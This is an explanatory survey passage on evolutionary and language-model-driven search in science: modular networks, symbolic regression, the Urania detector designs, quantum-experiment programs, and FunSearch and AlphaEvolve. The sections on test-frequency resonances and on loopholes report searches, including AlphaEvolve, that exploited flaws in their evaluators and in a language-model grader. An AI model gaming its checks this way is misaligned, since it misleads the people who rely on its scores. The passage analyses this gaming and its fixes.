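A reader can follow a large network only part by part, and the tone circuit had raised doubts about whether evolved systems have distinct parts. In 2005 Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon showed that whether they do can depend on the goal. *Environmental variability and modularity of bacterial metabolic networks* (Parter, Kashtan and Alon, 2007) summarises the result. Networks evolving towards a fixed goal usually had no separate modules. Even a network that started with modules soon gained connections that improved its score but blurred the divisions. When the goal kept changing but always combined the same sub-goals, a module evolved for each sub-goal. Evolution could then adapt the network to each new goal by rewiring the connections between modules.

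One of their tasks used an artificial retina with eight pixels. The network has to recognise certain patterns in the left and right halves, and its goal is to report either whether both halves contain one ("and") or whether at least one does ("or"). In *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013) used this task to test whether modules could evolve under a fixed goal if connections had a cost, as nerve fibres do. They ran 50 trials with the cost and 50 without, each with 1,000 networks and 25,000 generations. NSGA-II treated performance and cost, measured as the total squared length of the connections, as separate objectives, and it used the cost in only a quarter of its comparisons.

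| Median result, unless stated otherwise | Performance only | Performance and connection cost |
|---|---|---|
| Modularity | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Trials with left and right inputs in separate modules | 0% | 56% |
| Patterns classified correctly | 98% | 100% |
| Generations to adapt from "and" to "or" | 65 | 3 |
| Generations to adapt from "or" to "and" | 222.5 | 12 |

The modularity score compares the number of connections inside modules with the number expected by chance. Clune and colleagues found perfect networks with many combinations of connection cost and modularity, so selecting for performance alone did not favour modules. The perfect networks with the lowest connection cost were modular. Making mutations ten times as likely to remove a connection as to add one did not produce modules, so the modularity came from selecting for low connection cost.

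In this case, simpler networks also performed better, perhaps because they had fewer numbers to tune. Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues (2015) found in *The evolutionary origins of hierarchy* that a penalty on connections also arranges modules into levels.

Changing goals do not always produce modules. *Antagonistic Coevolution Drives Whack-a-Mole Sensitivity in Gene Regulatory Networks* reports a simulated contest between hosts and parasites in which the targets alternated but modularity did not increase. In *Specialization Can Drive the Evolution of Modularity*, Espinosa-Soto and Wagner (2010) propose another cause of modules, the need for a network to produce a new pattern of activity while keeping its old ones.

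Clune and colleagues wrote that modules make evolved networks easier to understand. This is plausible for the retina task, where each module handles one half of the retina. But penalising connections also made networks more modular, though by less, on a task that doesn't divide into parts, so anyone who finds a module in an evolved network still has to check whether it has a separate function.

### Whether a readable formula explains the data

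*Interpretable Scientific Discovery with Symbolic Regression* (2022) calls a model interpretable if a person can trace concisely how its output depends on its input. A formula can meet this standard and still be wrong. For Kepler's data on the six planets he knew, the closest formula to the law that Aldeia and colleagues report is

period = 1.98 × tanh(0.66 × distance − 0.56) + 0.78

in rescaled units. It has only ten nodes and accounts for almost all the variation in the data. But the tanh function levels off, so the formula implies that no planet, however distant, takes more than about 40 years to orbit the Sun. Uranus takes 84.

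Several formulas can also fit the same data equally well. Kahlmeyer and colleagues give the example of x² and x² + log x. At x = 100, these differ by less than 0.05%, so slightly noisy data can't distinguish them, although the extra term may matter scientifically.

Another test is to predict measurements outside the range of the original data. Zhao and colleagues compare errors inside and outside that range on four tasks. Always guessing the average would give an error of about 1.

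| Task | PySR, inside | PySR, outside | A-SR, inside | A-SR, outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First oscillator | 0.0009 | 0.31 | 0.0000002 | 0.0002 |
| Second oscillator | 0.0002 | 0.0098 | 0.0000001 | 0.0000005 |
| Growth of bacteria | 0.038 | 1.01 | 0.009 | 0.015 |
| Stretching of aluminium | 0.033 | 0.13 | 0.020 | 0.054 |

PySR's formula for bacterial growth fitted the original range well but was useless beyond it. Shojaee and colleagues found that methods that produced the correct form more often also tended to predict better outside the range, which supports testing a formula's predictions there when nobody knows the true formula.

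Scientists also ask whether a formula agrees with established theory. Kahlmeyer and colleagues describe AI-Descartes, which generates formulas from data and then uses an automated theorem prover to check whether they follow from known principles. Such a derivation can explain why a formula fits the data. Kepler's third law was short and correct, but it had no explanation until Newton derived it from gravity almost 70 years later. Scientists who strictly required a derivation would have rejected Kepler's law until then. They would also have rejected Planck's law, which began as a fit to data and helped to inspire quantum mechanics.

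Shorter formulas usually fit less closely. Aldeia and colleagues found that, on almost every scientific data set, the methods produced either longer formulas that fitted better than the accepted law or shorter ones that fitted worse. For Hubble's data on the speeds of galaxies, a three-node formula accounted for 86% of the variation. Longer formulas scored higher, but often because they fitted noise in the data, so choosing the short one may lose little real accuracy.

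Researchers also use short formulas to explain other models. Cranmer describes training a neural network on complicated data and then fitting formulas to what it has learned. Such a formula explains the network only as far as the two agree. This approach belongs to explainable evolutionary computation, which uses evolutionary methods to explain models and also tries to explain the evolutionary searches themselves.

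How short a formula can be depends on the operations allowed. The water-wave result takes many polynomials if each must cover one range of frequencies, but a single sum is enough if its terms can switch on and off. Zhou, Wadekar and Zaldarriaga also interpret the sum geometrically as the volume, apart from a common factor, of a slice through a box whose sides are the squared frequencies. The signs alternate because the calculation subtracts overlapping regions and then adds back what it has subtracted twice.

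## Gravitational-wave detectors designed by computer search

Krenn, Drori and Adhikari describe Urania, a program that searches for gravitational-wave detector designs, in *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors* (2023; published in *Physical Review X* in 2025). Dozens of its designs outperform a planned next-generation detector in simulation. The designs were very complicated, and the physicists made them understandable largely after the search, by removing parts until they could see how the rest worked. A preference for short formulas, by contrast, can make a result readable while the search is still running.

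### How LIGO measures a passing wave

Gravitational waves are ripples in space-time from violent events such as the merger of two black holes. The Laser Interferometer Gravitational-Wave Observatory (LIGO) has two L-shaped detectors in the United States with arms 4 km long. In each detector, a partly reflecting mirror called a beam splitter divides a laser beam between the arms, and mirrors at the far ends send the light back. The returning beams almost cancel at the output. A passing wave lengthens one arm and shortens the other, which changes how well the beams cancel and so how much light reaches the output. The first wave LIGO detected, in 2015, had a peak strain of about 10^-21, which means that the difference between the arms' lengths changed by that fraction of an arm's length. The change was about 4 × 10^-18 metres, or a four-hundredth of the width of a proton.

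At this scale, light is a source of noise. Photons arrive at random, so the brightness at the output fluctuates, and so does the push of the photons on the mirrors. A stronger laser makes the brightness fluctuations smaller relative to the signal but increases the fluctuations in the push. LIGO reduces the noise with "squeezed" light, which fluctuates less than usual in one property and more in another.

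### One grid for many layouts

Krenn and colleagues count 225 ways to arrange three mirrors and beam splitters around one laser, and 59,759 ways to arrange five, even without closed loops. Each arrangement also has its own lengths, reflectivities and other settings. Gradient descent can tune these settings but cannot choose the arrangement, because a mirror is either present or absent, which leaves no slope to follow.

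The researchers avoided this problem with a grid that contains many arrangements at once. Each cell has a beam splitter surrounded by four mirrors, or a device that routes light according to its direction of travel. Lasers and sources of squeezed light can feed the grid from three sides, and the detector is on the fourth. A mirror that lets nearly all the light through is almost the same as no mirror, so the program can gradually remove a mirror by changing a number. A 3 × 3 grid has up to 187 such numbers and a 5 × 5 grid up to 463. With the right settings, the grid becomes LIGO Voyager, the planned detector that served as the baseline.

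An existing simulator called Finesse calculates each design's noise and its response to a gravitational wave. Dividing the noise by the response gives the smallest strain the design can detect. The score is the average logarithm of this strain over 100 frequencies, plus penalties for light strong enough to overheat a mirror or overload the light detector. Other limits match those for Voyager, including a maximum length of 4 km for any light path.

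### Selection combined with gradients

Urania starts with a pool of thousands of designs, most of them random. It repeatedly copies one, choosing better designs more often, and adds a little noise to the copy's settings. A gradient-based method called BFGS then improves the copy, which replaces the original if it scores better. About 1,000 of these improvements run in parallel. Meanwhile, other processes pick designs from the pool, remove parts that have no effect and add the simpler versions to the pool.

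The choice follows a Boltzmann distribution:

chance of picking design i ∝ exp(−loss_i / T)

Here the loss is a design's score, where lower is better, and T controls how strongly the program favours good designs. With T = 1 and three designs whose losses are 1, 2 and 3, the program chooses them with probabilities of about 67%, 24% and 9%. It still chooses the weakest design occasionally, as in roulette-wheel selection.

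Urania combines selection with gradients. It is not a genetic algorithm, because it never mixes parts of two parents and relies on BFGS for improvements that a genetic algorithm would have to find by crossover and mutation. BFGS uses the slope of the score and estimates the score's curvature from how the slope changes between steps, so it can take long steps along narrow valleys. Urania most resembles the routing program that improved every child by local search.

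Ruiz-Gonzalez, Arlt and colleagues (2025) explain in *Neural surrogates for designing gravitational wave detectors* that the simulator, Finesse, cannot calculate gradients directly. The program has to change each number slightly and run the simulator again, so one gradient for 187 numbers takes at least 188 runs. The whole search used about 1.5 million processor hours, or 171 years on a single processor. Scores stayed almost level for long periods and then jumped when the program found a new arrangement that worked.

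Ruiz-Gonzalez and colleagues, including all three of Urania's creators, later trained a neural network to imitate Finesse. On a 3 × 3 grid, this cut the time needed to reach a given sensitivity from about 32 hours to less than three and a half, and the number of simulations from 25.6 million to 2.2 million. Finesse still checks the designs that the network rates highly, and the results become training data for the next round.

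### Designs tuned to the test frequencies

With fewer than 100 test frequencies, Urania produced the useless detectors mentioned earlier, which had narrow resonances at exactly the frequencies in the score. Suppose the score uses only five frequencies. A good detector senses a strain of 10^-24 at and between all five, so its average logarithm is −24. Another design senses 10^-25 at the five test frequencies but only 10^-22 elsewhere. Its average is −25, so it scores better, although it is 100 times less sensitive at almost every frequency a real wave might have.

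The remedy was to score designs at more frequencies. This probably works because a grid has a limited number of parts, which makes it hard to build 100 separate resonances. Some gaps remain between the frequencies. *ADAPT for Science* (2026), which uses a team of AI agents to search for detectors, also scores designs at 100 frequencies, each about 5.7% higher than the one before, so the gaps around 1,000 Hz are about 57 Hz wide. Scoring the finished design again at frequencies inside the gaps would show whether its original score depended on them.

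### How much better the designs are

For a fair comparison, Krenn and colleagues tuned more than 50 of Voyager's settings separately for each range of frequencies. They reasoned that a design that still beat Voyager must have a better layout, not just better settings. This assumes that the tuning found Voyager's best settings, which a gradient-based method can't guarantee.

| Target | Frequencies | Designs that beat tuned Voyager | Largest gain over tuned Voyager | Largest gain over original Voyager | Designs explained in detail |
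|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General use | 20–5,000 Hz | 7 | 4.2 times | 6.8 times | 1 |
| Mergers of very early black holes | 10–30 Hz | 10 | 2.2 times | 9.5 times | 0 |
| Supernovae | 200–1,000 Hz | 3 | 4.0 times | 5.0 times | 1 |
| Aftermath of neutron-star mergers | 800–3,000 Hz | 39 | 5.3 times | 9.0 times | 1 |

These figures come from the 2023 preprint. Its text gives a total of 50, but the numbers for the four targets add up to 59. *AI finds new ways to observe the most extreme events*, the Max Planck Institute for the Science of Light's announcement of the journal version, also mentions 50 top designs.

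The gains in the table apply at the most favourable frequencies. Averaged over its whole range, the best supernova design is only 1.6 times as sensitive as tuned Voyager. Even a modest gain can matter a great deal, though, because a detector that is twice as sensitive can detect events twice as far away and so covers eight times the volume. For the aftermath of neutron-star mergers, the preprint reports an average gain of 4.1, which would mean about 69 times as many events. The 2024 workshop version of *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors* gives a volume up to 50 times as large, which corresponds to a gain of about 3.7. Space.com's *AI designs 50 gravitational wave detectors that could outperform human-made ones* repeats the figure of 50 in its report on the journal version.

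All these gains come from simulations, and the comparison includes only quantum noise and noise from the lasers. Heat also creates noise by making the mirrors' coatings vibrate. When the researchers calculated this thermal noise for three simplified designs, they found it unacceptably high in those with very short cavities (the spaces where light bounces between two mirrors). A short cavity has a narrow beam, which averages the vibrations over only a small patch of the mirror. The main search had ignored thermal noise, so it did not penalise short cavities. The researchers raised the minimum length from 10 cm to 5 metres and optimised the three designs again. This helped, but the general-purpose design would still need better coatings to achieve its full gain at low frequencies.

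Manufacturing errors could also reduce the gains. Krenn and colleagues changed the parts' properties by 1% and by 0.1%, then retuned the lasers and other adjustable settings as an operator would. Retuning compensated for most of the changes, but a few parts would need to be made very precisely. The ST5 antenna's score included errors of this kind from the start, and Krenn and colleagues suggest doing the same in future searches.

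### How physicists worked out the general-purpose design

Rana Adhikari described Urania's raw designs as "really not comprehensible by people". He told Quanta Magazine, in *AI Comes Up With Bizarre Physics Experiments. But They Work*, that he would have called the design ridiculous if a student had proposed it, and that it took months to understand.

The program first simplified the designs automatically. It set each mirror and beam splitter to let through as much light as possible, or as little, and kept the change if sensitivity barely fell. This resembles how Thompson clamped the cells of his circuit. The program also removed spaces between parts when the spaces made no difference. This stage usually removed most of the lasers and sources of squeezed light.

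The researchers then simplified the remaining layout by hand. Some regions carried laser light but almost no signal, so a single laser of the right brightness and phase could replace each of them. Other groups of mirrors only delayed the light slightly, so one mirror could replace each group. The researchers then optimised the remaining settings again.

In the general-purpose design, two lasers shine in from the sides of the arms, and their beams meet at a beam splitter in the corner of the L. LIGO instead sends one beam into the corner. Each laser needs 36 watts, compared with 152 watts for Voyager's single laser. When the researchers replaced the two-laser arrangement with Voyager's in the simulation, the response to a wave was the same, so the arrangement did not explain the improved sensitivity. It would, however, leave operators with one fewer thing to control. It also resembles an arrangement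 that the physicist Ronald Drever had proposed decades earlier.

The important part was a 3-km cavity between the corner and the detector. To see what it does, suppose the light has small random fluctuations a in its brightness and p in its phase (the timing of its peaks), and the gravitational wave adds a signal s to the phase. Brighter light pushes the mirrors further away, which delays the light. The outgoing light then has

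brightness: a

phase: p − K·a + s

where K measures the strength of the push. A detector that reads only the phase picks up the unwanted term K·a. If it reads the phase plus K times the brightness, it gets

(p − K·a + s) + K·a = p + s

so the effect of the push cancels. For example, if K is 3 and both fluctuations have a typical size of 1, the noise falls from √(1 + 9), or about 3.2, to 1, while the signal stays the same.

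Ordinary detectors can read a fixed mixture of phase and brightness, but K is larger at low frequencies, where the mirrors have more time to move. The long cavity changes the mixture with frequency, so the cancellation can work across the whole range. Kimble and four colleagues had described such a scheme, called variational readout, in 2001. According to Quanta Magazine, the underlying principles came from Russian physicists decades ago, but nobody had pursued them experimentally.

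Krenn and colleagues supported this explanation by simulating a weak laser shining into the port where most of the quantum noise enters. When they varied the laser's brightness, very little of the variation reached the output at any frequency. The design differs from the older scheme in returning a small part of the light from the long cavity to the arms, which improves sensitivity at 30 Hz by a factor of 1.4.

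The Caltech Experimental Gravity web page *Generative Optical Design*, from Adhikari's group, gives a different explanation, in which the new layout counteracts an effect that limits the range of frequencies the arms can amplify. The page and the preprint also differ on which kinds of noise the search included. The preprint's explanation is better supported because it comes with simulated tests.

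Adhikari estimated that LIGO would have been 10–15% more sensitive all along if its builders had known about the idea. This gain is much smaller than those in the table, but a 10% increase in sensitivity would still let LIGO survey a volume of space about a third larger.

### Whether anyone understands the designs

The 2023 preprint already contained explanations of the general-purpose design and two others when the German magazine Spektrum reported that nobody understands why the AI's solution works. That had been true of the raw output at first.

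In the supernova design, light passes through a small cavity whose mirrors weigh only 10 grams, so the light can easily move them. To check whether this movement mattered, the researchers made every mirror infinitely heavy in the simulation. The signal became about 1,000 times weaker, while the noise fell only a little. The moving mirrors act as an "optical spring", an effect that physicists already knew from LIGO's layout but had not used in this form.

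The design for neutron-star mergers was the least intuitive of the three. The researchers explained a version that is only half as sensitive as the one Urania found, a loss they accepted to get a simpler layout. Their explanation therefore doesn't cover how Urania's version doubles the sensitivity, which increases the volume of space the detector can survey by a factor of eight.

The preprint gives no comparable explanation of the remaining designs, which number 56 if the total is 59 and include all ten designs for very early black holes. Krenn and colleagues examined several more of the best designs and found that the vast majority shared the two-laser arrangement, so these are partly understood. They put the collection online as the "Gravitational Wave Detector Zoo" for others to study. In its 2025 announcement, the Max Planck Institute said that many of the tricks were still completely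 alien to the researchers.

The unexplained designs are easier to investigate than Thompson's circuit was, because a researcher can measure the light anywhere in the simulated detector. The main obstacle is that analysing a single design can take months of skilled work. Klimesch and Krenn, in *Computational Discovery of Interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors*, argue that physicists will need new tools to interpret such designs.

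### MELVIN and a better notation

Mario Krenn had faced the same difficulty with smaller experiments. As a student in Vienna, he wanted to put three photons into the state

(|000⟩ + |111⟩ + |222⟩)/√3

Each photon can have the value 0, 1 or 2. Measuring the photons gives a random value, but it is always the same for all three. After weeks of failed attempts to design the experiment, Krenn wrote MELVIN, a program that tries combinations of standard parts such as mirrors and holograms. Scientific American reports that MELVIN found one correct design overnight, after a few hundred thousand trials. Like Urania, MELVIN simplified its designs before reporting them.

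Simplifying a design did not always make it understandable. In early 2016, another of MELVIN's designs made so little sense to Krenn that he suspected a bug, according to Scientific American's *AI Designs Quantum Physics Experiments beyond What Any Human Has Conceived*. He could tell from a list of parts how to build an experiment, but he had to follow every photon through it to learn why it worked.

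Krenn and his colleagues later found a clearer notation for these experiments and used it in a program called THESEUS. Krenn (2025) summarises the notation in *Towards an Artificial Muse for new ideas in Physics*. Each point in a graph is a path that a photon can take, and each line between two points is a source that can emit a pair of photons into those paths. The line's colour gives the photons' value, and a number on the line gives the source's strength.

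Suppose an experiment has four paths, A, B, C and D, and counts only the cases in which one photon arrives on each. The sources that fired must then cover every point exactly once. Four points can be paired in only three ways:

| Sources that fire | Colour | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A–B and C–D | 0 | 0000 |
| A–C and B–D | 1 | 1111 |
| A–D and B–C | 2 | 2222 |

If nothing reveals which two sources fired, the photons are in a combination of all three results. A suitable measurement of the fourth photon then leaves the other three in the state Krenn wanted. This method gives no fourth term because there is no fourth way to pair the points in the graph.

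According to Krenn, the new notation made the computer's search faster by orders of magnitude. It also helps human readers, though that gain is harder to measure. As the table shows, a reader can find every possible result by pairing points, without following any light through mirrors. The researchers have already proved that the graphs describe the experiments, so nobody has to repeat that part of the work to understand each new design.

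### Experiments that other researchers have built

PyTheus, a later program from Krenn's group, starts with a graph that contains every possible source, much as Urania starts with a full grid. It repeatedly adjusts the sources' strengths to bring the graph's output closer to the desired state. Sources whose strength falls to zero drop out of the graph.

Sören Arlt, then Krenn's student, used this approach to redesign entanglement swapping. Two entangled photons share a single quantum state even when they are far apart. In the scheme that Anton Zeilinger and colleagues proposed in 1993, photon A is entangled with photon B, and C with D. Measuring B and C together in the right way entangles A and D, which have never interacted. The program's design looked nothing like this, and Krenn was convinced it was wrong. Quanta Magazine reports that it was simpler than Zeilinger's and used an idea from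 another area of optics, in which several photons interfere. Krenn's team confirmed by a separate calculation that the design should work. In December 2024, a team led by Xiao-Song Ma of Nanjing University built the experiment and showed that it worked.

In 2018, Erhard and colleagues also created the three-photon state that MELVIN was written to find. Krenn lists their experiment along with later ones that put some of the computer-inspired ideas on photonic chips. These experiments fit on a laboratory table or a chip, so a team can test a surprising design without rebuilding a 4 km detector.

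Krenn's group has since tried to get a reusable idea directly from the computer. In 2026, Arlt and colleagues described a language model that writes short programs, each of which generates designs for a family of quantum states. The University of Tübingen's *AI develops easily understandable solutions for unusual experiments in quantum physics* presents this as a way to make the results easier to understand and apply. Gragera Garcés (2026) reports in *Meta-design* that some of the constructions were previously unknown.

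A simple family of designs shows why a program can be more informative than a list. In this family, any even number of points form a ring, with each point joined to the next by a line, and the lines alternate between colours 0 and 1. The points can be paired in only two ways, either by all the lines of colour 0 or by all the lines of colour 1. The photons are therefore either all 0 or all 1, however many there are. Someone given only the separate designs for four, six and eight photons would have to notice the ring and the alternating colours, whereas someone given the program could read both in a line or two.

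## Evolving computer programs with language models

Evolutionary algorithms can also search for programs. In genetic programming, random mutations change code without regard to its purpose, so they often break a working program. In the early 2020s, researchers began to replace these mutations with changes generated by a language model, a neural network trained on large amounts of text and code. The model takes some good earlier programs as input and generates a new one. An automatic evaluator runs and scores the new program, and a database keeps programs that score well or differ from the rest.

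### FunSearch and the cap set problem

In 2023, Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues presented a system of this kind, called FunSearch, in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*. They tried it on cap sets. A cap set is a collection of lists of n digits, each 0, 1 or 2, in which no three lists add up to a multiple of 3 in every position. For n = 2, the lists 00, 01, 10 and 11 form a cap set. Adding 22 would spoil it, because 00, 11 and 22 add up to 3 in both positions. For n = 8 there are 6,561 lists, and when FunSearch appeared, mathematicians knew the size of the largest cap set only up to n = 6.

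A FunSearch user writes an evaluator and a skeleton. For the cap set problem, the evaluator checks that a collection is a cap set and returns its size. The skeleton sorts all the lists by priority and goes through them in order, adding each one that doesn't complete a forbidden triple. FunSearch evolves only the function that sets the priorities. The initial version of this function gives every list a priority of 0.

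The database divides the programs into separate populations called islands. To write a prompt, FunSearch picks an island and draws two programs from it, favouring high scores and short code. It labels the worse program version 0 and the better one version 1, and the language model writes version 2. From time to time, FunSearch clears the worse half of the islands and restarts each with a copy of a good program from another island. Between restarts, a successful program can spread only within its own island, which slows the loss of diversity that hurt the genetic algorithm on the royal road.

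For n = 8, the largest previously known cap set had 496 lists. FunSearch found one with 512, though only in 4 of 140 runs. The evolved function repeatedly compares a digit near the start of a list with the matching digit near the end. Romera-Paredes and colleagues used this pattern to work out by hand a description of the set as four groups of 128 lists.

They learned more from the code for a related problem, finding how fast the largest cap sets grow as the lists get longer. This growth rate, called the capacity, had been proven to lie between 2.2180 and 2.756. FunSearch evolved a function that raised the lower bound to 2.2184. The function treated the 12 positions in a list as four groups of three, and the researchers confirmed that rotating the digits within any group left the collection unchanged. They then searched only for collections with this symmetry. The smaller search space let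 them use longer lists and raise the lower bound to 2.2202.

Fewer than 1% of the collections that would have given 2.2184 have this symmetry, but three of the five runs succeeded and all three found symmetric collections. This is probably because a shorter program can generate a symmetric collection. Searching for programs instead of lists therefore seems to favour regular solutions, which are also easier to describe.

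### What each part of FunSearch contributes

The supplement to *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* reports tests with parts of the system removed or replaced. The task was to build a collection of 3,003 lists, the largest possible size for a collection of its type.

| Version of FunSearch | Runs that found all 3,003 |
|---|---|
| Complete | 2 of 5 |
| One earlier program in each prompt instead of two | 1 of 5 |
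| One island | 0 of 5 |
| No evolution: the same starting prompt every time | 0 of 5 |
| No skeleton | 0 of 5 |
| A different language model, StarCoder | 0 of 5 |
| Random mutations instead of a language model | 0 of 5 |

With only five runs, the difference between 2 successes and 1 could be due to chance, but the average scores also fell most when the skeleton or evolution was removed. StarCoder still found collections large enough to beat the earlier bound on the capacity, so the choice of model mattered less.

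The random mutations inserted, deleted or changed operations from a fixed list. The researchers tuned the mutations so that they could in principle reproduce some of FunSearch's best programs, and kept finding operations missing from the list. After 50 million programs, these runs were still at least 240 lists short. But they did better than the researchers expected, which suggests that the skeleton and the evolutionary loop accounted for much of FunSearch's success. A FunSearch run with two million programs cost about $800 to $1,400.

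### AlphaEvolve

*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's successor to FunSearch. FunSearch evolved one Python function of up to 20 lines and needed millions of proposals. AlphaEvolve can edit files of several hundred lines in any programming language, needs only thousands of proposals, and can spend hours scoring each one.

The user marks the parts of the code that AlphaEvolve may change. Each prompt contains earlier programs with their scores, and may include equations or research papers. The language model Gemini 2.0 Flash makes many quick proposals, and a larger one, Gemini 2.0 Pro, makes fewer but better ones. A proposal usually gives passages of code to replace and their replacements, so the model does not have to rewrite the whole file. AlphaEvolve also evolves the instructions in the prompts, which it stores in a second database.

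Evaluation can proceed in stages, with easy tests first, so that bad programs use little computing time. The user can also have a language model grade qualities that are hard to define in code, such as simplicity. The main database combines islands with a method called MAP-Elites, which sorts programs by their features and keeps the best of each kind. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) gives program length as one such feature. A 20-line program that scores 80 can then stay in the database alongside a 200-line program that scores 95, and a later prompt may draw on the shorter program's ideas.

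Novikov and colleagues tested AlphaEvolve on two problems with one component removed or restricted at a time, running each version three times. For matrix multiplication, the results were worse without evolution, without the extra information in the prompts, without evolved instructions, with only a small language model, or when AlphaEvolve could change just one function. For the kissing number problem, which asks how many equal spheres can touch a central one, removing evolution or the extra information also made the results worse.

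### Faster multiplication and faster chips

Multiplying two 2 × 2 matrices the usual way takes 8 multiplications of numbers, but in 1969 Volker Strassen found a way that takes 7. A 4 × 4 matrix is a 2 × 2 arrangement of 2 × 2 blocks, so applying Strassen's method to the blocks and again within them takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications. AlphaEvolve found a method that takes 48 and works for complex numbers. This 2% reduction compounds when a program splits larger matrices into blocks, reaching about 8% for 256 × 256 matrices. For very large matrices, the theoretical results of late 2026 reduce the number of multiplications much more. Tech Jacks Solutions mentions an independent paper that achieves 48 with rational coefficients, which removes the need for complex numbers.

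AlphaEvolve evolved a program that searches for the 48 products by gradient descent, rather than evolving the products directly. Over 15 mutations, the program gained steps that add random noise, sometimes replace values at random, and push the numbers towards whole and half values. The evaluator then rounds the numbers and checks that the products give exactly the right answer. AlphaEvolve improved the best known counts for 14 matrix sizes in this way.

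AlphaEvolve also sped up the software that trains Gemini. It evolved rules for dividing large matrices into tiles that suit the chip, which made one important routine 23% faster on average and cut Gemini's training time by 1%. It made another routine, used by many language models, 32% faster. It also removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit in Google's AI chips (TPUs). This was a modest success, because the design tools used later in the process found the same saving independently.

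### Sixty-seven problems and several loopholes

In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and two colleagues, including the mathematician Terence Tao, tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. It matched the best known result on most of them, improved on several and fell short on others. They reported the failures too, so their study gives a better idea of the success rate than a list of records would.

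The evolved programs were usually search programs. Each had a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve the best solution found so far, and was scored on the quality of the result. One slow request to the language model could thus start a fast search through millions of candidates. For some problems, the program instead had to build a solution of any size, and was scored on many sizes at once.

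One of these programs builds Kakeya sets. Take a cube of p × p × p points, where p is a prime number and lines that leave the cube on one side re-enter on the other. A Kakeya set contains a complete line in every direction, and the aim is to use as few points as possible. If p leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4, the program's set has at most

p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8

points. For p = 5, that is 53 of the 125 points. The best earlier formula had the same first two terms, so the improvement is small. Google's reasoning system Deep Think proved the formula, and another system, AlphaProof, translated the proof into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. In four dimensions, Deep Think's proof involved elliptic curves, which explained why the formula had an irregular error term. AlphaProof could not handle that proof, so the mathematicians checked it by hand.

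Nikodym sets are similar, but every point in the space must lie on a line whose other points all belong to the set. In three dimensions, AlphaEvolve proposed a construction from complicated surfaces that was hard to analyse with Deep Think. The mathematicians replaced the surfaces with simpler ones, added a probabilistic argument and improved on both AlphaEvolve's result and the previous record. In two dimensions, AlphaEvolve at first missed a known construction. After the researchers told it what size was possible, it found several constructions of that size.

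The searches also exploited flaws in the evaluators. Some problems require a function that is never negative, but a computer can test only a limited number of points. If it tested only whole numbers, it would accept x² − x, which is zero at 0 and 1 but −0.25 halfway between. The gravitational-wave detectors with resonances at the test frequencies exploited the same kind of gap. In other cases, an evaluator relied on a cheap language model, and the search exploited its mistakes.

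An evaluator can also be correct but give the search too little guidance. One problem asks for an arrangement in which every cylinder touches every other. Counting the touching pairs gives no credit for pairs that almost touch, a problem shared with the royal road functions. The search made faster progress when the score depended on the distances between the cylinders.

Georgiev and colleagues usually needed at most a few hours to set up a problem. They also report that experts in a problem always got much better results than other users. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes subject experts who spent many months discovering which constraints and rewards led AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. The difference in time is plausible because many mathematical problems come with an exact definition of success, which scientists in other fields often have to work out.

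### Whether evolution helps more than repeated attempts

A strong language model might find the same solutions if simply asked many times. In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) tested this on nine of AlphaEvolve's mathematical problems. They compared ShinkaEvolve, an open evolutionary system, with two simple methods. In repeated sampling, the model writes a new program each time and the best one is kept. In sequential sampling, the prompt also includes some earlier programs, chosen at random from those that ran without errors, regardless of score.

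Each method used Gemini 2.5 models and had a budget of $20 per problem. Repeated sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine problems, and sequential sampling did so on six. The table shows results for five of the problems, with AlphaEvolve's published results for comparison.

| Problem | Better | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Repeated sampling | Sequential sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
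| Total radius of 26 circles in a square | Higher | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |
| Ratio of largest to smallest distance between points | Lower | 12.88926 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 |
| Uncertainty inequality | Lower | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |
| Sums and differences of sets | Higher | 1.1584 | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 |
| Spheres touching a central one in 11 dimensions | Higher | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |

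The cheaper methods slightly surpassed AlphaEvolve's 2025 results on the circles and the distance ratio. They fell far short of its result for touching spheres, which had beaten an earlier record of 592. AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget and more expert advice, so this gap does not show that its evolutionary method was better.

For the uncertainty inequality, which comes from the mathematics of waves, the way people stated the problem mattered more than the search. AlphaEvolve had lowered the best known value from 0.3523 to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues rewrote the problem to allow a wider class of functions, and all three methods then reached 0.3482, a gain about twenty times as large as AlphaEvolve's. Advice in the prompt also helped. All three runs with ShinkaEvolve's usual prompt, which contains hints about packing circles, reached the published result, compared with one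 of three runs with a plain prompt.

The comparison used only one ShinkaEvolve run per problem, and such runs vary a lot. In *Evolution or Illusion?*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) compared three evolutionary strategies on five tasks and found that their ranking depended on the budget. On one task, the strategy that looked worst with one run was the best with forty. Starting more searches could also be more useful than running one for longer.

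Evolution did better in other tests. *Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (2026) evolved programs that divide a mobile network's capacity among different services. Each method had ten runs of 64 proposals. Repeated prompting improved little after the first few attempts, while the evolutionary versions kept improving. *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling* (2026) reports that the simple methods of Gideoni and colleagues did worse than AlphaEvolve and ShinkaEvolve on three other kinds of problem, although the paper proposes a simpler alternative to evolution.

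Evolution therefore seems most useful when the model's first attempts are poor and small improvements raise the score. FunSearch needed it partly because its language model was weak by later standards. Evolution adds little if the model can reach the best possible answer within a few attempts.

Selection can do harm if the scores are noisy. Gideoni and colleagues evolved procedures that called a language model several times to solve competition mathematics problems, and scored each procedure on only three passes through the questions. The winning procedures owed their high scores partly to luck, and they did worse on new questions than a simple majority vote among the model's answers. Evaluating each procedure more times reduced the problem.

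### Later systems

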